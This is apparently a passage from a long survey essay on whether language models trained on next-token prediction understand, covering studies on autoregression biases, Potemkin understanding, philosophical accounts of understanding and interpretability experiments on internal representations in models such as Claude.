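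### What shaped a system and what it does

In 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing levels. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, such as their mother's face or the words of their language, so evolution produced a brain that learns. Alexander thinks it learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next. A person who learns this way can know that tigers pounce without knowing how their own neurons work.

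For a language model, the AI company takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensory input. Someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about having children or predicting anything, even though reproduction and prediction shaped their brain. Alexander sees no reason why a model should be thinking about the next token just because next-token prediction shaped it.

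He also claims, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But a child who remembers "six" predicts the word just as well for this particular sum. Adding becomes the better method once there are more sums than the child can remember, as in the compression argument. Children also count on their fingers and move objects, and a later section covers how much of their learning depends on that.

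Alexander's best evidence is about predicting a single token, the line break in text with lines of a fixed width. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined how Claude predicts where each line will break. As Alexander explains their result, Claude represents how far along the line it is as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and it compares quantities by rotating such curves. One dimension would have been too coarse, and a separate dimension for each possible count would have needed about a hundred. Predicting this token therefore involves keeping a count and comparing it with a limit.

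His argument works well against the claim that models "just" predict the next token. It gives much less support to the claim that models think, because it would apply to almost any mechanism. Even a huge lookup table built by next-token prediction wouldn't be thinking about the next token, since it wouldn't be thinking at all.

Alexander's complaint overlaps with Millière and Buckner's criticism of the redescription fallacy. They accept that some questions about a model can be answered before it is trained. Mathematicians can prove, for example, that a transformer of a given design cannot solve certain problems in a single pass. But they think researchers have to study the trained model to answer most questions about its abilities.

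This counts against Hinton as well as the sceptics. He infers from the training task that a good predictor must understand, and they infer that it can't, but neither inference is based on what training produced. Millière and Buckner also cite Rogers (2024), who points out that a surprising ability often has a mundane source in the data. A model that suggests plausible chess moves is less impressive if its training data included thousands of games.

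### Where training stops

Perfect prediction might well require a model of the world, but no language model predicts perfectly. If a text gives the product of two secret 300-digit primes and then the primes, no known method will let the model predict them in a reasonable time. Training continues even though the model's loss on that line stays high.

Suppose the detective story has six suspects. A model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2.6 bits on the murderer's name. If it has learned that crime writers like to pick the least suspicious character, it might give the right name a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. If it has followed the clues and is 95% sure, its loss is 0.07 bits. Solving the murder therefore reduces the loss by less than one bit compared with knowing the habits of crime writers, and only on a single token of a novel that may have 100,000. If readers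 have discussed the ending online, remembering the name is easier than either.

Sutskever could fairly answer that following the plot helps predict many other words, such as those describing what a frightened witness says or who avoids a question. Most of the training pressure towards understanding probably comes from these words. But shortcuts also help predict each of them, and how much of the prediction depends on understanding is an empirical question.

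Rare material has little influence on training, because even a method far better than memorization may barely lower the average loss. If an eight-digit sum appears once in every 10 million tokens, learning to add such numbers lowers the average loss by less than three millionths of a bit per token. Training may still produce the procedure, especially if shorter sums are common and the same circuit handles both.

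The loss also doesn't show whether a model adds 36 and 59, has memorised the answer, or estimates that the answer is in the nineties and separately works out that it ends in 5. The estimate would have to be far more precise for eight-digit numbers, so a model that estimates might fail where one that adds succeeds. Millière and Buckner therefore treat good performance as evidence of competence that later tests can overturn. They add that a model may also fail despite having the ability, because something unrelated gets in the way.

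### Embers of autoregression

If training on prediction affects how a model solves other problems, the model should do better when the correct answer is likely text than when it is unlikely, even where likelihood is irrelevant to the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction). They reasoned as biologists do when they relate an animal's abilities to what it needs to do. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely on stored seeds much less.

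One of the eleven tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding means shifting every letter back, whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it wasn't. It counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29 it also answered 30, which is a much more common number in text.

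GPT-4 also did better on familiar versions of a task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common online than those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but turned the 12-place version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

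These errors are evidence against the model following a reliable general procedure, but it could still be following an unreliable one. Suppose it decodes letters unreliably, so that the coded text seems to fit the right sentence only ten times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common in ordinary text, a model that takes both into account will rate the wrong sentence ten times more likely. People reading bad handwriting do something similar. With perfect decoding, the letters would rule out the wrong sentence, however common it was.

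Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, found a way to separate the two influences. They treat a model's preference for one answer over another as a sum,

y = u + δ + η,

where u is the preference it starts with, δ is the evidence in the prompt and η is noise, all measured as logarithms of odds. They then asked small open models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Random letters favour no shift, so δ is zero and averaging over many strings leaves u. The models still preferred some shifts to others, and each had its own favourites. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the models really calculate in this way, only that the sum is a useful summary of their behaviour.

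Difficulty with the procedure itself also seems to play a part. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions for a model. The method improved results on shift ciphers more for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions covered what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet.

### What reasoning models changed

GPT-4 answered these questions in 2023, so its accuracy doesn't show how well newer models do. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to solve problems through a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave o1 some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Overall, o1 did much better, and on the original tests it was about as good at rare versions of a task as at common ones.

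Accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, o1 also did better on common versions than on rare ones again. For instance, it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". It also wrote much longer chains of thought for rare versions of some tasks, even when it got almost all of them right.

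Models from 2026 still show a related pattern in counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Half of the measured limits were 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317 and then failed abruptly. Many models gave round numbers beyond their limits. Letting a model reason first made no difference in the median case, although it used 224 times as many tokens.

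The round numbers resemble GPT-4's answer of 30, but likelihood doesn't explain all the results. One Gemini model often answered exactly 100 too low, which looks more like a counter that dropped a hundred than a guess at likely text. But the counter isn't fully abstract, because one leading model could count up to 89 items separated by commas and only 19 of the same items separated by section signs. Counting identical items is also an odd task, because a model's notes can't refer back to a particular one. Three models that Dai and Fan tested could follow chains of pointers much longer than their counting limits.

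Researchers still disagree about how to explain the successes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that these models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. He compares their chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that some of the best-known negative results came from a quirk of obsolete models, and that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The critics interviewed for the article accept that findings on small open models may not apply to the newest models.

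Even the successes don't clearly support Sutskever's argument. In 2023 he said that post-training teaches a model how to behave but gives it no new knowledge, so its understanding comes from prediction. This claim is harder to defend for a model trained to solve huge numbers of problems with checked solutions. Soares and Yudkowsky think prediction requires understanding, but they also say that current models no longer purely predict, because training rewards them for succeeding at tasks as well. If such a model reasons well about a new problem, training on prediction may have supplied most of the ability or only a starting point.

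### Whether brains predict words too

Alexander's comparison depends on the claim that human brains learn by prediction. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs of prediction while people listened to speech. They first had 50 people guess each next word in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast. On average 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". How predictable people found each word correlated strongly (0.79) with the probability assigned by GPT-2, an early language model.

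Nine other people, epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains, only listened to the podcast. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word as a vector and tested whether the vectors could predict the electrical signals around the time of the word. The vectors predicted the signals better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain constantly predicts the next word, even when listeners aren't asked to, but they don't claim that brains and models process words by the same internal mechanisms.

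The timing is hard to interpret, however, because neighbouring words are related. After "salt and", the next word is often "pepper". If a brain were still responding to "salt", a researcher could partly predict "pepper" from its signal, even if the brain had predicted nothing. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this by removing the information that the previous word carried, and the effect remained. But words also depend on others further back. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that such dependencies could produce the early signals. In a commentary on their work, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) likewise says that the apparent encoding of future words may come from the statistics of language.

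Another line of evidence is that the internal states of language models are good at predicting brain activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) compared 97 ways of representing language with brain scans of five people listening to stories. Representations that were better for predicting the next word fit the scans better, with a correlation of 0.85. But the fit also correlated strongly with how useful a representation was for other language tasks, including translation into German, so a correlation of this kind does not show that the brain is performing the task.

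Antonello and Huth also compared the layers within a model. If models matched the brain because they predict, the late layers, which are best at predicting the next word, should match it best. But the middle layers did better in nearly every part of the cortex they examined. Antonello and Huth think that next-word prediction is one of many tasks that lead a system to discover useful features of language, and that brains may have found similar features in another way. They accept that the brain may predict, but they don't think this kind of evidence proves it.

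Alexander's argument needs a stronger claim than any of these experiments tested. The participants were adults who already knew the language, so even clear evidence of prediction would show what the brain does while listening, not how it learned what the words mean or how to add.

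## The views that understanding comes in kinds and degrees, or depends on interpretation

Arguments about next-token prediction usually treat understanding as something a model either has or lacks. Some philosophers and scientists instead divide it into levels or kinds, so that a model can have one without another. Others think that ordinary conversation with a chatbot is good evidence that it understands, whatever happens inside it.

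### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding (concepts, facts and principles), each of which involves a different sort of connection and corresponds to a structure that researchers can look for inside a model.

A concept corresponds to a feature. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond most strongly to that bridge alone, and changing it should change what the model writes. It isn't enough for the feature to become active whenever the bridge comes up, because a feature for bridges in general would do that too.

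Beckmann and Queloz call the level of facts "state-of-the-world understanding". It consists of learned links between features, so that activity in one raises or lowers activity in another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances.

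The model could have reached its answer simply because those words often occur together in medical text. But when the researchers traced the links, they found that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann think this supports trusting the model, but only on this type of case.

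A principle corresponds to a circuit that computes answers the model would otherwise have to store one by one. This is the most debatable of the three pairings. Many adults can do long division but can't explain why it works, and a teacher would hesitate to say they understand it. Similarly, a circuit could carry out a procedure without giving the model an understanding of it.

Beckmann and Queloz use the tiers to classify the mechanism a model uses for a particular task, not to rank whole models, because one model can repeat memorised text, use a shortcut and run a general procedure.

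### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Several kinds of process often contribute to a language model's output at once. Queloz and Beckmann call such models "polyphonic", a word for music with several independent voices. They compare each layer to a new panel of jurors, who read the notes left by earlier panels and add their own. The notes stand for the model's active features. Some jurors are experts, while others just count how often a name comes up in the evidence. Nobody is in charge, but the jury must finally give one verdict, which stands for the next token.

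The evidence for this picture comes mostly from small models. In one experiment, researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own, then repeated the search while penalising the reuse of connections. In twenty searches, they found several sets with little overlap, and no connection was indispensable.

Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that checks whether an argument's logical form is valid, and other mechanisms that respond to how plausible its content is. The model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples and edible fruits, although both are valid if apples exist.

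Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of what they call sound circuitry. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states mirror the parts of a subject that matter for the task, and that it uses this match to get reliable answers. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it has sound circuitry that the case activates, that is applied correctly and that controls the output.

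A wrong answer can therefore have several causes. The model may have no sound circuitry for the task, the circuitry may stay inactive, or other mechanisms may outweigh it. A model trained on Manhattan taxi routes, which a later section covers, had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track its position on it. A model that has to answer in a single pass may also not have enough computation to use what it has learned.

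Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's circuitry is, and hold is how reliably that circuitry determines the model's answers. A student who can prove a theorem at home but panics in exams has deep understanding with a weak hold.

The distinction matters for understanding what post-training does. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 experiment on a base model and a reasoning model. The base model could already make the reasoning model's moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudge the base model towards it, which closed most of the performance gap. So at least in this case, the reasoning model's advantage came largely from using existing abilities at the right time.

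### Two bad inferences

Queloz and Beckmann think that habits of judgment which work well on people go wrong with such systems. They name two fallacies.

In the "localisation fallacy", researchers find a sound circuit that does a task, then see the model do the task while that circuit is idle. They conclude that nothing sound produced those answers, so the model didn't understand. That conclusion follows only if the circuit they found is the only sound one, and the GPT-2 searches suggest there may be others.

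Researchers commit the "heuristic exclusion fallacy" when they find that a shortcut contributed to an answer and conclude, because the shortcut is unreliable by itself, that the answer didn't come from understanding. This reasoning is fair for a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more", but in a model, several rough methods can correct one another. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit, as a later section explains.

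Both points seem right, but they only rebut an argument against understanding. They give no reason to think that a better mechanism exists in any particular case. Anyone who explained every failure by appealing to hidden, sound circuitry would have a theory that no test could refute, so Queloz and Beckmann need to find the circuitry.

They also warn against inferring understanding from success. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it did so reliably. But the model was using actors' names, some of which went with positive reviews in the training data and others with negative ones. Swapping one name for another often reversed its classification.

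### Potemkin understanding

A model's explanation of a concept can also be misleading evidence of how well the model will apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to define concepts and then use them.

They begin with why a short exam can test a person at all. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each piece as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, which form part of a set F_h of human interpretations. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get example after example wrong in the same way. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that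 no human misunderstanding gets entirely right:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A language model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, so the model could answer every question in S correctly and still have f ≠ f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

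In their main experiment, a correct definition served as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts that it had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
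| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for classifying examples looks worse than it is, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing.

In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line must rhyme with the third, and the second with the fourth. But given an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

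Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are not valid tests of models, and that models' grasp of concepts is often incoherent as well as wrong. To measure incoherence, they had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether their answer was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so its failures look more like consistent misunderstanding than incoherence.

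A sceptical reader might object that people also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. A measured rate of human error on the same tasks would have been a stronger reply, but they don't give one. They did check whether a definition alone was too weak a keystone by also requiring some correct classifications, but this helped only modestly.

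Queloz and Beckmann read the rhyme example differently. They point out that the model's apparent understanding is not just a façade, since the model could explain the scheme and spot the error. They see this as polyphonic understanding, in which the mechanisms for explaining a rule and for following it may be separate.

By Queloz and Beckmann's own definition, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", because no sound circuitry was in control. The two readings therefore disagree only about whether the model had a usable grasp of rhyme that failed to reach the output.

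Looking inside the model while it writes the third line could help decide this. If some internal state represents the need to rhyme with "out" but other mechanisms outweigh it, then strengthening that state should produce a word like "shout". Researchers have done something similar with models that made mistakes in balancing brackets, raising accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening the more reliable mechanisms. If researchers found no such state, or found one that was active only when the model was explaining the scheme, the Potemkin reading would be more plausible. Either result would apply only to the model they examined, and the models in the original study are now well over a year old.

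### Taking conversation at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that philosophers have made the question much harder than it is. On their view, when somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that the capital is Paris. They treat this as a simple observation and the right place to start.

From there, Cappelen and Dever follow connections that people rely on every day. They argue that anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean, and that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it and therefore believes them. Answering a question is also an action, they argue, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", but deliberately leave consciousness out.

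This resembles interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, roughly, to have beliefs just *is* to behave in ways that make sense when others interpret the behaviour as coming from beliefs. Cappelen and Dever make the weaker claim that conversation is evidence of a mind. They compare it to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. He could be innocent, but that possibility doesn't make it unreasonable to think he is the killer. Similarly, Block's machine and Searle's room show that fluent conversation could mislead us, which is true of any evidence.

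One objection is that people see minds where there are none. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, call this the Eliza effect, after ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that fooled some people into believing it understood them. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and would put people's accuracy well over 99%. A company vice-president who didn't realise he was typing to ELIZA asked to talk in person after four sentences. People have spent far longer than that talking to current models.

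The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks. Until recently, only people could hold a long conversation, so the rule "if it talks fluently, it has a mind" would have been right nearly every time. That record doesn't show whether the rule works for chatbots. Cappelen and Dever discuss a version of this worry, and reply that people also attribute minds to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours. That suggests people don't judge by appearance, but not that they judge correctly, since a fictional creature has a mind because its author says so. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect human-centred assumptions, though it agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy contains such assumptions too.

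Cappelen and Dever's argument about mistakes is stronger. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. So GPT-4o's bad rhyme wouldn't show that it understands nothing. But we can't tell from ordinary conversation whether a model based a correct diagnosis on the disease or on words that often occur together. If that difference matters to whether the model understands medicine, somebody has to run more careful tests or look inside the model.

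### Another kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer, whose view is less settled, describe human understanding as based on concepts, by which they mean mental models that include what causes what. People form these models from little data and try to keep them simple. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is astronomy, which went from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's explanation by gravity. In 2022, they described language models as working mainly through enormous numbers of correlations.

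The language model BERT came close to human performance at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct answer. When they altered the questions to remove these cues, BERT did little better than chance.

That case is a plain failure of understanding, but Mitchell and Krakauer also ask what to say about a system that keeps succeeding by using correlations, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures with superhuman skill. They suggest that such systems may have a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, suited to problems with vast amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data and clear causes. They also leave open the possibility that applying the word "understanding" to language models is a category error, like asking whether a library understands its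 books.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding or say how to evaluate it, so their suggestion is hard to test. Without some limit on what counts as a mode of understanding, any good predictor could have one of its own.

### Whether the word has changed its meaning

A definition of understanding that allows for degrees can still be precise. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) measures understanding by whether a model's confidence stays consistent across related claims and different wordings. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 when asked one way and 0.6 when asked another. A trader who could bet at those prices would buy at 0.6, sell at 0.8 and keep the difference whether or not the claim was true. By this measure, the smaller the guaranteed profit a limited class of such traders can make, the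 better the model understands.

Dragonevskiy found that the confidence of small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, was nearly consistent within one question format. It was less consistent across formats, or between a claim and its negation, and traders could exploit the differences to make up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy also argues that next-token prediction encourages some of this inconsistency. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and each group writes in its own style 80% of the time. The best possible predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other, because the style is evidence of which group the author belongs to. More text of the same kind wouldn't change this.

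But a model can be consistent and wrong about almost everything. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that consistency is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

Sceptics can object that all such accounts replace the ordinary meaning of understanding with a different one. A teacher who asks whether a pupil understands fractions isn't asking about betting losses or sound circuitry. If researchers redefine understanding as something they can measure in a model, finding it there is weak evidence of understanding in the usual sense.

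Queloz and Beckmann openly say that they are redesigning the concept of understanding. They defend this by arguing that people who rely on AI need the concept. A doctor with an unusual case wants to know whether to trust a model's diagnosis. She can't tell from the mathematics of the network, because the same description applies whether the diagnosis is right or absurd. A score of 95% on a medical test isn't enough either, since the model might have earned it with shortcuts that fail on this patient. So she asks whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease, and whether it fits the model's answers about treatment. Philosophers mention these same things when they try to define understanding.

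This shows that the doctor needs to distinguish good mechanisms from bad ones, but not that she has to call the good ones understanding. A pocket calculator has sound circuitry for multiplication that always determines its answer, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands multiplication. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the calculator has a tiny range and can't explain, predict or find errors. That seems reasonable, but it makes understanding depend on a wide set of connected abilities, and the Potemkin results suggest that a language model can have some of these abilities without the others.

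### Where the views part

Much of the dispute over the word will survive any experiment. But the views also disagree about four things that researchers can investigate.

Beckmann and Queloz's whole framework requires that some of a model's internal states stand for things, whereas Titus thinks that statistical patterns among words explain the model's behaviour without such states. Interventions can help to decide between these views. Cappelen and Dever, unusually, think that their conclusion doesn't depend on whether a model's internal states stand for things.

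A model that holds a fact stably across different wordings and uses should apply a correction made in one sentence to inferences that share few words with it, without having to learn each consequence separately. If Shanahan is right that a bare model only encodes which words are likely to follow others, there is no obvious reason for the correction to carry over in this way.

It also matters whether models find principles or accumulate shortcuts. One can test this by checking how far a model's method works beyond its training examples, and whether it fails gradually, suddenly or only when the wording changes. This is a better test than counting shortcuts, because several shortcuts can combine into a reliable method.

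The last disagreement is about how people learn and understand. Alexander thinks that humans also learn largely by prediction, Harnad thinks that their words depend on contact with the world for their meaning, and Mitchell and Krakauer stress causal models formed from little data. If children first memorise number words as a string and only later learn what they mean, human understanding may differ less from trained prediction than it seems. But the contrast is real if learning those meanings requires handling objects, or some ability that children have before they learn any number words.

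## Whether a model's internal states stand for things

Titus's claim that word statistics explain what models do depends partly on whether any of a model's internal states stand for things, such as a bridge or a disease. Philosophers largely agree in outline on what makes a state stand for something, so researchers can look inside models for states that qualify.

### Information, use and error

According to Millière and Buckner, a state stands for X if it carries information about X, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong about X.

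Yetman defines carrying information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing a state R reduces uncertainty about X:

I(R; X) = H(X) − H(X | R)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | R) is the uncertainty left for somebody who knows R. If half the sentences in a collection have plural subjects, somebody guessing whether a subject is singular or plural starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the state lets them guess right 90% of the time, for singulars and plurals alike, 0.47 bits remain, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

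Yetman requires only that this amount be greater than zero, which is easy to satisfy. English plurals tend to be a letter longer than singulars, so a state that tracked only word length would carry some information about grammatical number. The second condition rules out many such states, because the system also has to use the information to produce its behaviour.

The frog illustrates the third condition, since its state for flies is wrong when a bee triggers it. Yetman doesn't think representation requires the possibility of error, but Millière and Buckner do, and they explain how to test for it.

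Their example is subject-verb agreement. A probe that reads whether the subject is singular or plural tests the first condition. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which erasing this information made a model worse at choosing the verb, tests the second.

The error test needs a mistake that the model makes without intervention. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "plural" at that point, the model may have represented the subject as plural. Researchers can then push the state towards "singular". If the model now writes "is", that is evidence that the false internal value caused the wrong verb. If the probe instead reads "singular" before any intervention, the state for the subject was right, and something else overrode it, such as a tendency to match the verb to the nearest noun.

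But grammatical number is a property of the text, so a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that a model has any state that stands for a bridge.

There is a mathematical reason to expect states that carry information about more than grammar. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat text as the product of hidden variables, such as its topic, tense or sentiment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained on next-token prediction represents a text x by a state f(x) of roughly this form:

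f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

Each z is one hidden variable, p(z | x) gives the probabilities of its possible values given the text, A is a fixed matrix that mixes them, and b is a constant. In principle, one could unmix the state and read off, for example, how likely the text is to be about medicine.

The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong. The text has to leave almost no doubt about the hidden variables, and the model has to be an ideal predictor of its kind. The theorem also assumes that concepts produced the text, and it covers only the first condition. Beckmann and Queloz give the sceptic's reply, which is that any system that compresses text efficiently will have states that correlate with whatever produced the text, but a correlation doesn't make a state *about* anything.

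### A bridge and a disease

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz report that it became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for pictures. The feature carried quite specific information, because it reached its strongest activity only for that bridge, although other bridges and San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly.

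To test whether the model used the feature, the researchers turned it up, and the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment pushed the feature to ten times its maximum in ordinary operation, so it shows that the feature can control the output, but shows less about what the feature normally does. Beckmann and Queloz also treat the answer as a misapplied concept, on the theory that training gave the feature the function of representing the bridge. But the researchers forced this error on the model, while the test in the agreement example concerns mistakes that a model makes without such intervention.

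Other features are harder to explain by which words occur together. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. A colon rarely stands for eyes, so the feature has to depend on how the colon is used in that text.

The preeclampsia case described earlier, from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku published in 2025, is better evidence that a model uses its features. The features for the disease were active on their own, and suppressing them made the model ask about a symptom of a rival diagnosis. That change made medical sense, whereas turning up the bridge feature mostly produced nonsense. But this was a single case, and the model had diagnosed it correctly. The error test would require cases that the model misdiagnosed, to see whether the features for the wrong disease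 were active.

### Unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many more interventions of this type on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To name the models' internal states, they first found, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction in a model's activity that makes it more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, so the direction for "spider" reflects a general readiness to mention spiders.

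One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on each of the two larger models. The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction simply has some "8" mixed into it. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has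 computed "8".

The same exchange can also change several answers. After swapping "France" for "China", the researchers asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. This comes close to the test suggested earlier for Titus's view, in which changing one state makes a model treat Paris as an Italian city in every respect. But the France example was one of the better ones. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the right new answer in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and it failed most often where the original direction had been only weakly active.

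Titus could correctly reply that the model learned all this from patterns among words, but the explanation now has to include an internal state that the model uses in the same way for questions about capitals, languages and continents. The remaining disagreement is then mostly about whether to call that state a representation.

A model's grasp of a concept may not depend on a single state. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the old currency. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted in the middle. So the model doesn't write Spanish using the same state that it uses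 to answer questions about Spanish.

They found the same split in the line-break task that Scott Alexander discusses. When they asked the model how long a line was, it answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke the line. Queloz and Beckmann argue more generally that a model may represent what people would call one concept in several partly overlapping ways. If that's right, it's too simple to say that a model has a state for X without also saying what the model uses that state for.

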